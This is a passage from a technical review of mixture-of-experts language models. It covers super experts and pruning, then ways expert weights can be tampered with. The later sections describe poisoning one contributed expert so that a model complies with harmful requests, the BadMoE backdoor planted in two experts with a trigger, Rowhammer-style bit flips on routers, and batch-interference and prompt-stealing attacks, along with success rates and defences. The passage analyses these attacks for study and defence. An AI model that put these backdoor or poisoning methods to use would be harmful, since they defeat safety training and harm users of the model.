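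Removing three random experts does not cause the collapse. A stricter control removed experts in the last layers that also have extreme outputs. Removing three of these from Qwen3 gave a perplexity of 8.71, and removing two from DeepSeek-V2-Lite changed perplexity from 6.31 to 6.32. An extreme output is therefore not enough to make an expert essential. The early experts matter because their outputs shape the attention in nearly every later layer, while an extreme output near the end has few layers left to affect.

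The random controls are weaker for DeepSeek-R1. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token. Each layer has only one shared expert and 256 routed ones, so a random draw will rarely include a shared expert. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of removing super experts from the effect of removing five experts that are always active. Removing five ordinary shared experts would help separate the two.

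### How general the phenomenon is

In late 2026, Ali and colleagues applied the same identification procedure to three models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they found the same two super experts as Su and colleagues, with nearly the same peak value (1,432 against 1,424). They removed these experts, let the router select replacements, and compared the results with removing two other experts from the same layers. Removing both super experts lowered average accuracy on nine tasks by 8.86 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.82 to 9.93), and removing only the stronger one lowered it by 5.17 points. Removing half of the model's 1,664 routed experts, chosen with a good ranking, lowered it by 5.96 points.

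The loss of 8.86 points is well below the 16.37 that Su and colleagues reported for the same two experts, but much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On five question-answering and common-sense tests that both studies used, the average losses were 14.65 and 15.5 points. The finding for DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore seems solid.

The results were different in the other two models, OLMoE and Moonlight. Values in OLMoE's residual stream are about 100 times smaller than in DeepSeek's, too small to reach the procedure's fixed threshold for massive activations. Ali and colleagues used a version without a fixed scale, which flagged one expert. Removing that expert changed average accuracy by −0.17 points, with an interval of −0.57 to +0.24, so any effect was too small to detect. In Moonlight, the activations grew smoothly from layer to layer, without the jump that marks a super expert.

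Four of the six models in the two studies have super experts, so Su and colleagues go too far in calling them an inherent feature of mixture-of-experts language models. The second study independently confirmed only the result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The number and arrangement of experts don't determine whether a model has super experts, since Moonlight matches DeepSeek-V2-Lite in both respects but has none.

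Ali and colleagues tested the removal in OLMoE on multiple-choice questions and perplexity, so they could have missed a super expert that mattered only for long answers. In the other study, the worst damage appeared when models had to write long answers.

Experts are probably not the root cause of massive activations and attention sinks, since models without experts develop them too. In those models, an ordinary feed-forward layer has the same role as a super expert. Su and colleagues cite work in which changes to attention, such as a gate on each head's output, eliminated the extreme values. Super experts would be less necessary in a model with such a gate, although neither study tested one.

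### Why the total gate weight matters

When a layer loses an expert, the gate weights of the remaining experts may change too. Even if their proportions stay the same, a change in their total can be as damaging as losing a super expert. Suppose every gate weight is multiplied by A. The stream after the layer is then

r_new = r + A h

if there are no shared experts. Like the fixed scaling factor in some models, A leaves the routed shares unchanged but alters how much the layer contributes relative to the stream. If r has length 100 and h has length 20 at right angles to it, the layer normally turns the stream by 11.3 degrees. With A = 2, it turns the stream by 21.8 degrees. Every mixture-of-experts layer adds a similar error, and later layers receive inputs unlike those they saw in training.

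Cheng and colleagues isolated this effect by deactivating half the experts and leaving their places empty. The surviving experts either kept their original gate weights or had them rescaled to sum to 1. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's perplexity rose from 9.00 to 17.21 with the original weights and to 258,622 with the rescaled weights. Both versions kept the same experts and differed only in the scale of the weights.

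The rescaling is harmful there because DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses raw softmax values, which sum to less than 1. If the remaining experts' weights on a token sum to 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies every contribution by five. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with weights that sum to 1, and the same two choices gave it perplexities of 11.23 and 11.54. Removing the normalization damaged Qwen3. When the router filled the empty places and used the raw softmax values, perplexity rose to 111.84, compared with 8.01 for the intact model.

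Ali and colleagues studied the more usual case, in which the router always replaces the deleted experts. Suppose four experts have softmax values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two run on each token, and someone deletes the first. The second and third experts now run, and their weights depend on the rule:

| Router's rule in training | Weights before deletion | After deletion, scale used in training | After deletion, other scale |
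|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.333 |
| Renormalized | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.429, 0.286 |

For the raw router, the other scale comes from applying the softmax to only the three remaining experts. For the renormalized router, it comes from dividing by 0.7, the sum before the deletion. The experts' proportions are the same under both scales, and only the total differs.

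The next table breaks down the losses mentioned earlier for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and adds two models trained with renormalization. It shows how many points of average accuracy each model gained from the scale it was trained with, with the same experts deleted in both versions.

| Model | Renormalized in training | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | no | +4.50 | +3.39 | +3.09 |
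| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | +0.79 | +4.67 | +8.47 |
| Moonlight | yes | −0.17 | +1.68 | +1.60 |
| Granite-3.0-3B | yes | +0.28 | +2.08 | +0.27 |

With half the experts deleted, the scale used in training was better for all four routers. The three differences smaller than half a point could be due to chance.

Moonlight and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are the most informative pair because they have the same arrangement of experts but opposite renormalization rules. Renormalizing helped Moonlight and harmed DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The Moonlight results also fit an explanation based on scale. With a quarter of its experts deleted, not renormalizing left the total gate weight at 96 percent of the correct value on average and did no detectable harm. Harm appeared with half the experts deleted, when the total fell to 71 percent, and with three quarters deleted, when it fell to 42 percent.

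The evidence for Moonlight and Granite is weaker than for the other two models because the experts to delete were chosen using only one sample of text. Half-pruned Granite also scored only 4 to 6 points above guessing.

The two studies disagree about OLMoE. Ali and colleagues found that the original raw values worked better than the softmax over the remaining experts, but Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in an instruction-tuned version, where perplexity was 233 with the softmax and 352 with the original values. The studies used different versions of OLMoE and deleted different experts, and both perplexities are so far above the intact model's 10.89 that their order may mean little. When Cheng and colleagues forced the remaining experts' weights to sum to 1, perplexity rose to 16,073. Large errors of scale were the most damaging in every model they tested, but the effect of moderate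 errors is harder to predict.

A setting in the model's configuration controls whether its router renormalizes, so changing that setting could severely damage the model without altering any weight in its checkpoint.

### What output size says about importance

Super experts are easy to find because their outputs are so extreme. REAP, a method for deleting experts, applies a similar idea to the whole model. It averages each expert's gate-weighted output length over the tokens on which the expert runs:

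score_i = average over tokens with i in T of g_i ‖E_i(x)‖

This is the numerator of the routed share. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. Ali and colleagues compared REAP with other ways of ranking experts by deleting half the experts and keeping the gate scale used in training. The figures below are accuracies averaged over nine tasks and two samples of the text used to compute the scores.

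| Ranking | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 43.4 | 55.0 |
| Average output length | 47.5 | 60.4 |
| Average gate weight × output length (REAP) | 49.2 | 60.8 |
| Frequency × variability of output (MoNE) | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| Sum of squared gate-weighted lengths (SGE) | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| Nothing deleted | 66.8 | 67.2 |

Every ranking that uses the experts' outputs did better than ranking by load, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite most of that advantage comes from keeping one expert. Ranking by load deletes the stronger of the two super experts because it processes too few tokens to rank in the upper half of its layer. When Ali and colleagues kept that expert and otherwise followed the ranking by load, average accuracy rose by 5.46 points with one sample and 5.28 with the other, to about the level of REAP. OLMoE has no known super expert, so its results are better evidence that output size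 helps to rank ordinary experts. Deleting little-used experts to defend against backdoors also risks removing a super expert.

He, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *TENP*, report a similar pattern in Qwen1.5-MoE. The intact model's average accuracy was 61.2. With 40 percent of the routed experts deleted, it was 32.6 when the experts were chosen at random, 39.8 when they were chosen by load, 43.1 by gate weight, and 48.0 by the score of Dong and colleagues, which uses output length.

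These results are consistent with Engmann and colleagues' finding that the length of a contribution is a weak indicator of its importance on a single token. An average over many tokens can help choose which half of the experts to keep, even if it doesn't show which expert matters most for a particular answer.

The scale of the gate weights after pruning can distort comparisons between methods of ranking experts. REAP normally renormalizes the remaining experts' gate weights, which suits routers trained with renormalization. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the experts that REAP kept gave an accuracy of 56.6 with renormalization and 60.5 with the original scale. MoNE, which replaces each deleted expert with its average output, scored 59.8. REAP's choice of experts therefore looks worse than MoNE's with renormalization and better without it, even though REAP's ranking is the same in both cases.

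The length of an expert's output also doesn't measure its direction. He and colleagues point out that an expert can have a large gate-weighted output even if it only returns a copy of its input. They multiply the score by one minus the cosine similarity between the expert's input and output, which gives such an expert a score near zero. This correction made little visible difference in their results. With 40 percent of its experts deleted, DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 48.9 on four tests using the corrected ranking and 49.0 using the score of Dong and colleagues, which accounts for direction in another way.

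A more serious limit of checking only for large outputs is that it would miss important experts whose outputs are of ordinary size. Ali and colleagues compared two ways of choosing half of OLMoE's experts for deletion. Average accuracy was similar, but one choice lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.6 to 4.3 points, to about the level of guessing. They traced the loss to experts in the early and middle layers. Fourteen experts differed between the two choices on both samples of text, and their median output size was at the 52nd percentile.

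Which experts matter also depends on the task. Ali and colleagues ranked OLMoE's experts with MoNE's score, first on general text and then on school mathematics problems. The switch changed about a third of the experts in the half to be deleted. The intact model solved 45.5 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 44.3 percent after deletion based on mathematics and 0.7 percent after deletion based on general text.

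## How expert weights come to be altered

After training, a developer publishes a checkpoint that includes the expert weights, other people may copy, convert or recombine it, and an operator loads the result into GPU memory. The ways the weights can change during this process differ mainly in who has access and to how much of the model.

| Route | Who could make the change | What they can reach | Where the change sits |
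|---|---|---|---|
| Republished checkpoint | Anyone who can upload to a model hub | Every weight | The downloaded file |
| Contributed expert | The expert's own developer | One expert in each layer | The file, just as its developer released it |
| Storage, conversion or serving | The operator's staff or software, or an intruder | Every weight, and the settings | The operator's copy |
| Memory fault | Nobody, or another user of the same hardware | Usually one or a few bits | Memory, until the weights are reloaded |

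In the attacks described below, researchers altered their own models or simulated the alteration. These experiments show what is possible, but not how often anyone has tampered with a public checkpoint.

### A modified copy of the whole model

Someone could alter an open mixture-of-experts model and upload it to a model-sharing hub such as Hugging Face, under a similar name or as a conversion to a more convenient format. The attacker can change any weight, including those of routers and experts together, and test the result for as long as they like before publishing it. Rewriting one expert in one layer of Kimi K3 would change about 0.001% of the model without changing the size or layout of its files. The attacker's main limitation is that they can't control whether anyone uses the copy.

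BadMoE needs this kind of access because it changes attention modules as well as experts. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) object in *MOEVIL* that this makes BadMoE less relevant to real services, because outsiders can't alter how those services train their models. The objection holds for an attacker who supplies one part of somebody else's model, but not for republished checkpoints, since anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open model before uploading it. A user who checks the copy against the original developer's signature or checksum would notice the change, but a version labelled as fine-tuned or converted is supposed to differ from the original.

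### Experts from outside contributors

A developer can also build a mixture-of-experts model, nicknamed a FrankenMoE, out of parts that other people trained. The developer takes several fine-tuned versions of one ordinary language model, each good at a different task, uses their feed-forward layers as the experts, and adds a new router to every layer. The developer then trains the assembled model briefly on examples of the tasks, sometimes adjusting only the routers. Kim and colleagues cite Branch-Train-Mix, a method from Facebook AI Research, and MergeKit, a software package that automates the assembly. Their commercial example, from 2025, is Dataloop AI, which offers applications built from public fine-tuned models.

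Training only the routers saves money, but it exposes the model to altered experts. Whoever contributes an expert has set all of its weights, in every layer, and this training leaves them unchanged. The routers learn from ordinary task data, so they don't learn which expert should handle a dangerous request. Each expert also processes a large share of the tokens. In a model that runs two of its four experts on each token, the average expert runs on half of all tokens, compared with 1.6 percent in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

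Kim and colleagues tested what one hostile contributor could do. Their attacker took a model that was good at mathematics, trained it to comply with harmful requests, and shaped it so that routers trained later would tend to choose it for those requests. The attacker then published the model, and a service provider combined it with safe experts for coding, common-sense reasoning and medicine before training the routers. The attacker never saw the provider's routers, training process or other experts.

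The harmfulness score below is the percentage of 520 harmful requests for which a separate classifier judged the model's answer harmful. Kim and colleagues tested small Llama and Qwen models.

| Model tested | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics expert alone, unaltered | 0 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics expert alone, poisoned | 96.54 | 98.27 |
| Assembled model, all four experts safe | 0.58 | 2.50 |
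| Assembled model, one expert poisoned by the new method | 79.42 | 64.04 |
| Assembled model, one expert poisoned by the stronger of two existing methods | 51.92 | 35.19 |
| Assembled model, one expert poisoned by the weaker of two existing methods | 0.77 | 6.15 |

The last row shows that assembly can protect a model. An expert that complied with nearly every harmful request on its own had almost no effect once it was combined with three safe experts and the routers seldom chose it. The new method overcame this protection mostly by influencing the routers. In 11 of the Llama model's 28 layers, the poisoned expert's average gate weight exceeded 0.33 at the start of harmful answers. These routers give unselected experts a weight of zero and no expert a weight above 1, so the expert must have run on more than 33% of those tokens. Kim and colleagues say that the average guarantees the expert's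 selection, but it doesn't guarantee selection on every token. They measured the expert's gate weights but not the length of its output vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether it also dominated the routed sum.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed that the assembled Llama model contained a poisoned expert. Relative to the four specialists, the model scored 96.4 percent on mathematics, coding, reasoning and medicine with the poisoned expert and 95.7 percent without it. Adding two more safe experts lowered the harmfulness score only to 54.62. A router that picked a single expert at random, with nearly even odds, lowered it to 32.88, while one that ran all four experts on every token left it at 64.04.

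Kim and colleagues then tried several defences on the Llama model:

- **A defensive expert.** The provider used the attacker's own technique to make the coding expert attract harmful requests and refuse them. The score fell from 79.42 to 29.81, but the provider has to know how the attack works.
- **Safety training of the routers alone.** This worked well against one poisoned expert. It largely failed when two or more of the four were poisoned, because it leaves the harmful experts as they are.
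- **Safety training that also changes some expert layers.** This greatly reduced harmfulness even with two or three poisoned experts, at the price of about 3,500 times as many trainable weights.

An easier precaution, testing each expert alone, would have caught this attack. The poisoned mathematics expert answered more than 96 percent of the harmful requests when tested this way, whereas none of the eight unaltered experts answered more than 8 percent. Kim and colleagues reply that many public fine-tuned models are unsafe without anyone having poisoned them, so a provider that rejected them all would lose useful abilities. Even if the provider didn't reject them, it would know which experts needed retraining. However, the tests wouldn't expose a backdoor unless they included its trigger.

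Signatures and checksums do not help against a hostile contributor. The provider receives exactly the weights that the contributor released, so they pass these checks.

### Storage, conversion and serving

Operators rarely run a checkpoint exactly as they received it. Software converts the weights to another number format, splits them among GPUs and replaces the original code with faster routines. Anyone with access to this software could alter the weights, and the software can also introduce errors by itself. *Ekka* (2026) describes such errors, which make a model's answers worse, inconsistent or wrong without causing a crash or a warning. To find the cause, the Ekka software compares the faulty system with a trusted reference implementation of the same model.

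Conversion can go wrong in some additional ways with mixture-of-experts models. The order of the experts doesn't matter as long as the router's rows are in the same order. If a conversion program swaps two experts but leaves the router unchanged, the router sends each expert the other's tokens. Counting the weights or checking their average size would not reveal the error, because every original weight is still present. Conversion could also get the renormalization setting wrong, with the effects described in the previous section.

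### What one flipped bit can do

Memory holds each weight as a row of bits, and a fault can flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Stray particles and ageing hardware occasionally cause these flips. The damage depends almost entirely on which bit flips.

Many models use the bfloat16 format, which has 16 bits: one for the sign s, eight for an exponent e and seven for a fraction f. The stored number is

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

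A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2^−7, so e is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits gives 11111000, which is 248. The weight becomes 1.28 × 2^121, or about 3.4 × 10^36. The other 15 bits do far less:

| Bit flipped | New value of the weight | Size compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 | The same |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10^36 | 2^128 times as large |
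| Next four exponent bits | 5 × 10^−22 to 0.00004 | Smaller by a factor of 2^64, 2^32, 2^16 or 2^8 |
| Last three exponent bits | 0.16, 0.04 or 0.02 | 16, 4 or 2 times as large |
| A fraction bit | 0.0081 to 0.0139 | At most 39% larger or 20% smaller |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of an ordinary weight multiplies the weight by 2^128 if its absolute value is less than 1. If the absolute value is between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or an invalid number.

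Suppose the flipped weight is in an expert's down matrix, where it connects one intermediate entry to one output entry. If the intermediate entry and the expert's gate weight are both 0.1, the expert adds 3.4 × 10^34 to one entry of the residual stream. This is far larger than any other contribution, so the expert's routed share is effectively 100 percent. The original BadMoE proof reached dominance by letting an expert's weights grow without limit, and flipping a single bit can bring a weight about as close to that as the number format allows.

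An expert that dominates the stream in this way disables the model but doesn't let an attacker choose its answers. The huge contribution always falls in the same entry of the stream, whatever the text. The next RMSNorm squares the entries, usually in a 32-bit format that can't hold numbers above about 3.4 × 10^38. The square here would be about 10^69, so it overflows to infinity, and dividing by infinity turns every entry of the normalized vector into zero. The next layer therefore receives no information about that token. The same happens in later layers, because nothing they add can cancel the huge entry, and the final vector gives no basis for choosing one word over another. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer would need a much smaller and more carefully directed change.

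A bit flip in the up matrix does less harm in DeepSeek-V4 because the clamps described earlier would cut a very large but finite entry to 10 or −10.

In the router, the same flip changes which tokens an expert receives. If one positive weight in an expert's router row becomes 3.4 × 10^36, the sign of the matching entry of x decides the expert's score. The router then selects the expert for every token where that entry is positive and for none where it is negative. The expert's output for a given input is unchanged, but it could receive nearly half of all tokens.

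A flipped bit does less damage in formats with a narrower range. In float16, which has only five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.01 into about 655. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that language models recovered best from errors in quantized integers, then float16, then float32, and worst from errors in bfloat16. In Sun, Coalson and colleagues' *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a dense model kept nearly all of their accuracy under memory faults that harmed the bfloat16 version.

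### Faults in routers and in experts

A mixture-of-experts model should tolerate random memory faults better than a dense one, because it doesn't use most of its weights for any given token. Two studies tested this and got conflicting results on multiple-choice questions.

Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-MoE, which runs 2 of 16 experts per token, with the smaller dense model in the same series. They flipped one random bit at a time. The table gives accuracy for cases where the model used the faulty weight while processing the prompt.

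| Test | Dense, no fault | Dense, memory fault | MoE, no fault | MoE, memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 85.20 | 83.82 | 90.43 | 89.77 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 84.00 | 81.67 | 85.81 | 84.31 |

The mixture-of-experts model lost 0.66 and 1.50 points, while the dense model lost 1.38 and 2.33. Errors in calculation, rather than in stored weights, harmed the two models about equally.

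Sun and colleagues compared a model that runs 2 of 8 experts with its dense counterpart. They flipped two bits in one weight, because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. The mixture-of-experts model was slightly more vulnerable than the dense one on multiple-choice tests, but less vulnerable when the models had to write translations or answers.

Huang and colleagues explain their result by saying that faults in inactive experts have no effect. Sun and colleagues explain theirs by saying that an error from one faulty expert spreads to other tokens and changes which experts later routers select. They add that a multiple-choice answer comes from a single pass over the prompt, when this spreading is at its worst. In longer answers, later tokens may avoid the faulty expert.

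An expert that is idle on one token may still run on another token in the same prompt. If Phi-3.5-MoE routed tokens evenly and independently, an average expert would run at least once in 93 percent of 20-token prompts. Experts would therefore rarely stay idle for a whole prompt unless routing was uneven, and Huang and colleagues report that 20 to 30 percent of the experts were active on these two tests. A model with less concentrated routing might therefore benefit less. The two studies also used different models and flipped different numbers of bits, so comparing them can't show which explanation matters more.

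Routers are more sensitive to faults per weight. Sun and colleagues placed two-bit faults only in routers and ran a translation test. The selection of experts changed in 78.6 percent of trials, and at least one word or word piece of the output changed in 47.4 percent of those, or about 37 percent of all trials. On average, two standard measures of translation quality fell by only 2.1 and 1.8 percent. Many changes of expert evidently led to an equally good translation, which is consistent with the redundancy among experts described earlier.

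Huang and colleagues agree that a single router error can severely harm a model, but they add that random faults rarely hit routers because routers hold less than 0.1 percent of the weights. The comparisons with dense models spread faults over attention layers as well as experts, so they do not isolate the effect of faults in experts. Ranking routers against experts would require placing the same faults first in routers alone and then in experts alone, using the same model and the same test.

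The most detailed measurements for the matrices inside an expert come from dense models, whose feed-forward layers have the same structure. Huang and colleagues introduced calculation errors into different parts of the last block in three dense models and tested them on BoolQ. Errors in the output of the down matrix did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 82–85 percent to 72–77 percent. Errors in the outputs of the gate and up matrices did the least. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the down matrix mapping a long vector to a shorter one, which concentrates the error. A simpler reason may be that the down matrix writes directly to the residual stream, while errors in the other two must pass through the down matrix first. Either explanation should also apply to experts, but these measurements don't test that.

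### Faults that someone causes

Random faults mostly hit weights and bits that matter little. A person who can choose which bit to change is much more likely to alter one that matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B's super experts depend on three of its about 30 billion weights. A random fault would almost never hit one of these, but anyone can download the model and look for them.

The best-known way to flip bits in memory is Rowhammer. A program reads certain rows of memory over and over, and the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to access. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of an Nvidia GPU, an A6000. Their attacker is another customer whose programs take turns with the victim's on the same GPU. SecurityWeek reported that one flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80 percent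 to 0.1 percent, and that Nvidia confirmed the findings and pointed customers to error-correcting memory. The experiment didn't involve mixture-of-experts models.

Two later attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use bit flips in GPU memory to take full control of the computer, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. An attacker with that much control could presumably rewrite any weight in memory and would no longer depend on single bit flips.

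Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied the effects of flipping chosen bits in routers. They report that some experts run much more often when a model is about to end its answer. When they flipped three router bits for each of these experts, the router selected those experts less often and the models wrote far longer answers, which could cost a customer who pays by the token a lot of money. They simulated the flips and did not carry out the attack on real hardware.

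In Mixtral, altering six bits, which affected two experts, made answers on a news-classification test about three times as long but barely changed accuracy, from 0.838 to 0.840. On a summarization test, however, the same alteration cut overlap with reference summaries from 0.362 to 0.102. The claim that the attack largely preserves quality does not hold at all for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where altering the router for six experts cut accuracy from 0.810 to 0.380 on news and from 0.919 to 0.020 on movie-review sentiment.

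Some of the extra length may also come from general damage. Switching off 50 randomly chosen experts in Mixtral made its news answers nearly eight times as long. The choice of experts still matters, since switching off the 37 most associated with endings made the answers about 28 times as long.

A bit flip in memory does not change the stored checkpoint, so an operator who verifies the file before loading it will find it correct. Reloading the weights removes the fault. Until then, the altered weight affects every user whose tokens are routed to its expert.

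### Interference that leaves the weights intact

Some attacks exploit how a layer handles many users' tokens at once, without altering any weights. They depend on the capacity limit described earlier. An attacker whose tokens arrive first could fill an expert's capacity, so another user's tokens in the same batch would lose that expert's contribution.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed that malicious queries can change a model's output on harmless queries in the same batch. They call the work a proof of concept in a toy setting. The attacker has to share a batch with the victim, and the system has to limit how many tokens each expert accepts. They also tested several countermeasures. Some stopped the attack entirely, and others made it much less effective.

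Dropping tokens can also leak information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack on expert-choice routing in which the attacker learns another user's prompt from how dropped tokens change the attacker's own results. The number of queries to the target grows with the vocabulary size and the square of the prompt's length. In its general form, the attack also requires queries to a local copy of the model, and their number doubles with each additional expert in every layer. For a model with 32 layers of 8 experts, this multiplies the number of local queries by 2^256, which is more than any computer could run, so an attack on a model of that size would need a shortcut.

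## Backdoors confined to a few experts

BadMoE, the attack introduced with the dominance proof, directly tests whether altering a few experts is enough to plant a backdoor. In the current version of the study, Wang and colleagues altered two experts in a single layer, chosen because they processed few of the target task's tokens. They also made small changes to the attention modules, but left the router and all other experts unchanged.

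The attack doesn't change the router, so it needs a trigger that the router already sends to the chosen experts. Wang and colleagues checked this routing on 600 news prompts containing the trigger before changing any expert. At least one trigger token reached at least one of the two chosen experts in all 600 prompts for Mixtral and OLMoE, and in 593 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

They attacked these three models on six tasks. Four were text classification tasks, in which the backdoor made the model give a fixed wrong label. In the other two, it made the model add an insult to its answer or refuse an ordinary request. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over three training runs, along with the best result from four ordinary backdoors, whose triggers are words or phrases chosen without regard to routing.

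| Task | Mixtral, BadMoE | Mixtral, best ordinary | OLMoE, BadMoE | OLMoE, best ordinary | DeepSeek, BadMoE | DeepSeek, best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film sentences | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 98.3 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| News topics | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.1 |
| Emotion in tweets | 61.6 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 53.8 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
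| Planted insult | 97.8 | 98.7 | 100 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 90.8 |
| Planted refusal | 99.7 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 |

BadMoE reached at least 97.8 percent in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions are all on tweets, where its results in Mixtral and OLMoE also varied between runs by standard deviations of 18 and 20 points. The ordinary backdoors also did poorly on this task, so the weakness probably comes more from the task than from altering so few experts.

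Without the trigger, the altered models behaved normally. Their accuracy on the four classification tasks was at most 0.7 points below that of models fine-tuned on only clean data. Wang and colleagues also ran 2,464 inputs without the trigger, including program code, long documents and text in 15 languages, through models with the planted insult. Only one input, a news item given to the DeepSeek model, produced the insult.

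The planted behaviours are simple, though. The insult counts as a success if the answer contains one particular word, and the refusal if it contains any of several stock phrases. The experiments therefore don't show that an attacker could use two experts to produce a more flexible behaviour, such as writing code with a subtle flaw. The three models are also old and small by current standards, with at most 64 routed experts per layer, far fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3. Wang and colleagues say they have not examined whether the attack scales.

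### What confining the change adds

BadMoE beat the best ordinary backdoor in 11 of the 18 combinations, tied in two and lost in five, mostly by small margins. Its main advantage is consistency, since any one ordinary backdoor can fail badly. On the insult task in the DeepSeek model, one succeeded only 10.2 percent of the time and another 0.2 percent.

This comparison tests the choice of trigger more than the choice of what to alter. For the four ordinary backdoors, Wang and colleagues retrained the same two experts and the same attention modules as for BadMoE. A separate experiment on the insult task compared retraining two experts with retraining all of them:

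| Experts retrained | Mixtral, ordinary trigger | Mixtral, BadMoE trigger | OLMoE, ordinary trigger | OLMoE, BadMoE trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.0 | 96.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Two | 96.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 99.5 |

With an ordinary trigger, restricting the change to two experts lowered the attack's score by about 2 points in Mixtral and 5 in OLMoE. With BadMoE's trigger, the restriction made almost no difference. An attacker can therefore leave nearly all the experts untouched and the attack will be almost as effective.

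The bottom row also raises doubt about whether the backdoor is only in the two retrained experts. The ordinary trigger worked about 95 percent of the time, even though it was not chosen to reach those experts. The retrained attention modules may have changed the trigger's vectors so that the router sent them to those experts, or the modules may have contained part of the backdoor themselves.

Altering more experts can produce a much cruder backdoor. Wang and colleagues adapted BadEdit, an earlier method that edits weights directly, to change the down matrix of every routed expert in one layer. In Mixtral, the attack had a 98.7 percent success rate on film reviews, but accuracy on reviews without the trigger fell to 50.7 percent, no better than chance. The success rate means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that always gave the attacker's label would score 100 percent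 without responding to the trigger.

### Does it matter that the experts are little used?

BadMoE is based on the idea that changing a rarely used expert interferes less with ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering two experts with low, medium or high load, or two chosen at random, while keeping everything else the same. The table shows attack success rates.

| Experts altered | Mixtral, insult | OLMoE, insult | Mixtral, news | OLMoE, news |
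|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Middling load | 96.2 | 74.7 | 97.6 | 91.9 |
| High load | 84.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Random | 80.8 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 98.4 |

Little-used experts gave the best result in three of the four cases. In the fourth, news topics in Mixtral, the most-used experts did slightly better and reached 100 percent. In OLMoE, experts with middling loads did worst on both tasks, so the results don't simply worsen as load rises. That would be odd if low use were the main reason the attack works.

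The choice of experts also had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on clean news items stayed between 92.0 and 92.8 percent for every choice, and the quality of clean answers on the insult task barely changed.

"Little used" overstates how rarely Mixtral ran the altered experts. The model runs two of its eight experts on each token, so the average load is 25 percent, and the altered experts had loads of 19.6 and 22.4 percent on ordinary prompts for the insult task. The description fits OLMoE better, where the altered experts had loads of 1.9 and 0.3 percent, compared with an average of 12.5 percent.

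A low load on one task also says little about the next. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately altered two OLMoE experts whose use differed sharply between general instructions and summaries of conversations:

| Altered expert | Load on instructions | Rank | Load on summaries | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 4.5% | 55th | 72.3% | 1st |
| 10 | 9.9% | 35th | 55.5% | 2nd |

The backdoor worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions. On summaries, one altered expert ran on nearly three quarters of the tokens, yet the model did as well as one fine-tuned on clean data (35.07 against 34.89 on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries). The retraining had evidently taught the experts to behave differently on the trigger while changing little about how they handled conversations. The attack does not depend on the altered experts being rarely used, though rare use may give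 the attacker some room for error.

Wang and colleagues attacked Mixtral in seven layers, and success rates on two classification tasks were above 98 percent in all of them. Success on the insult task depended more on the layer.

### Tests of cause and effect

To test whether the two altered experts were responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the models on 200 triggered prompts and either computed those experts' outputs with the original weights or set the outputs to zero. They also ran the opposite test on 200 prompts without the trigger, forcing the altered experts to run while keeping the number of selected experts and the total gate weight the same.

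| Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Triggered prompts* | | | |
| None | 196 of 200 | 198 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| Altered experts use their original weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered experts output zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two other experts use their original weights | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Two other experts output zero | 197 | 198 | 199 |
| *Prompts without the trigger* | | | |
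| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered experts forced to run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both interventions on the altered experts reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 98 percent or more to 0 out of 200. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9 percent, but the drop is large enough to show that the backdoor depends on these experts.

Only one of the two controls is informative. The attack never changed the other experts, so restoring their original weights does nothing, and the counts had to match those in the first row. Silencing two other experts shows that the backdoor doesn't collapse whenever a layer loses any two experts, which fits the redundancy that Engmann and colleagues found in ordinary models.

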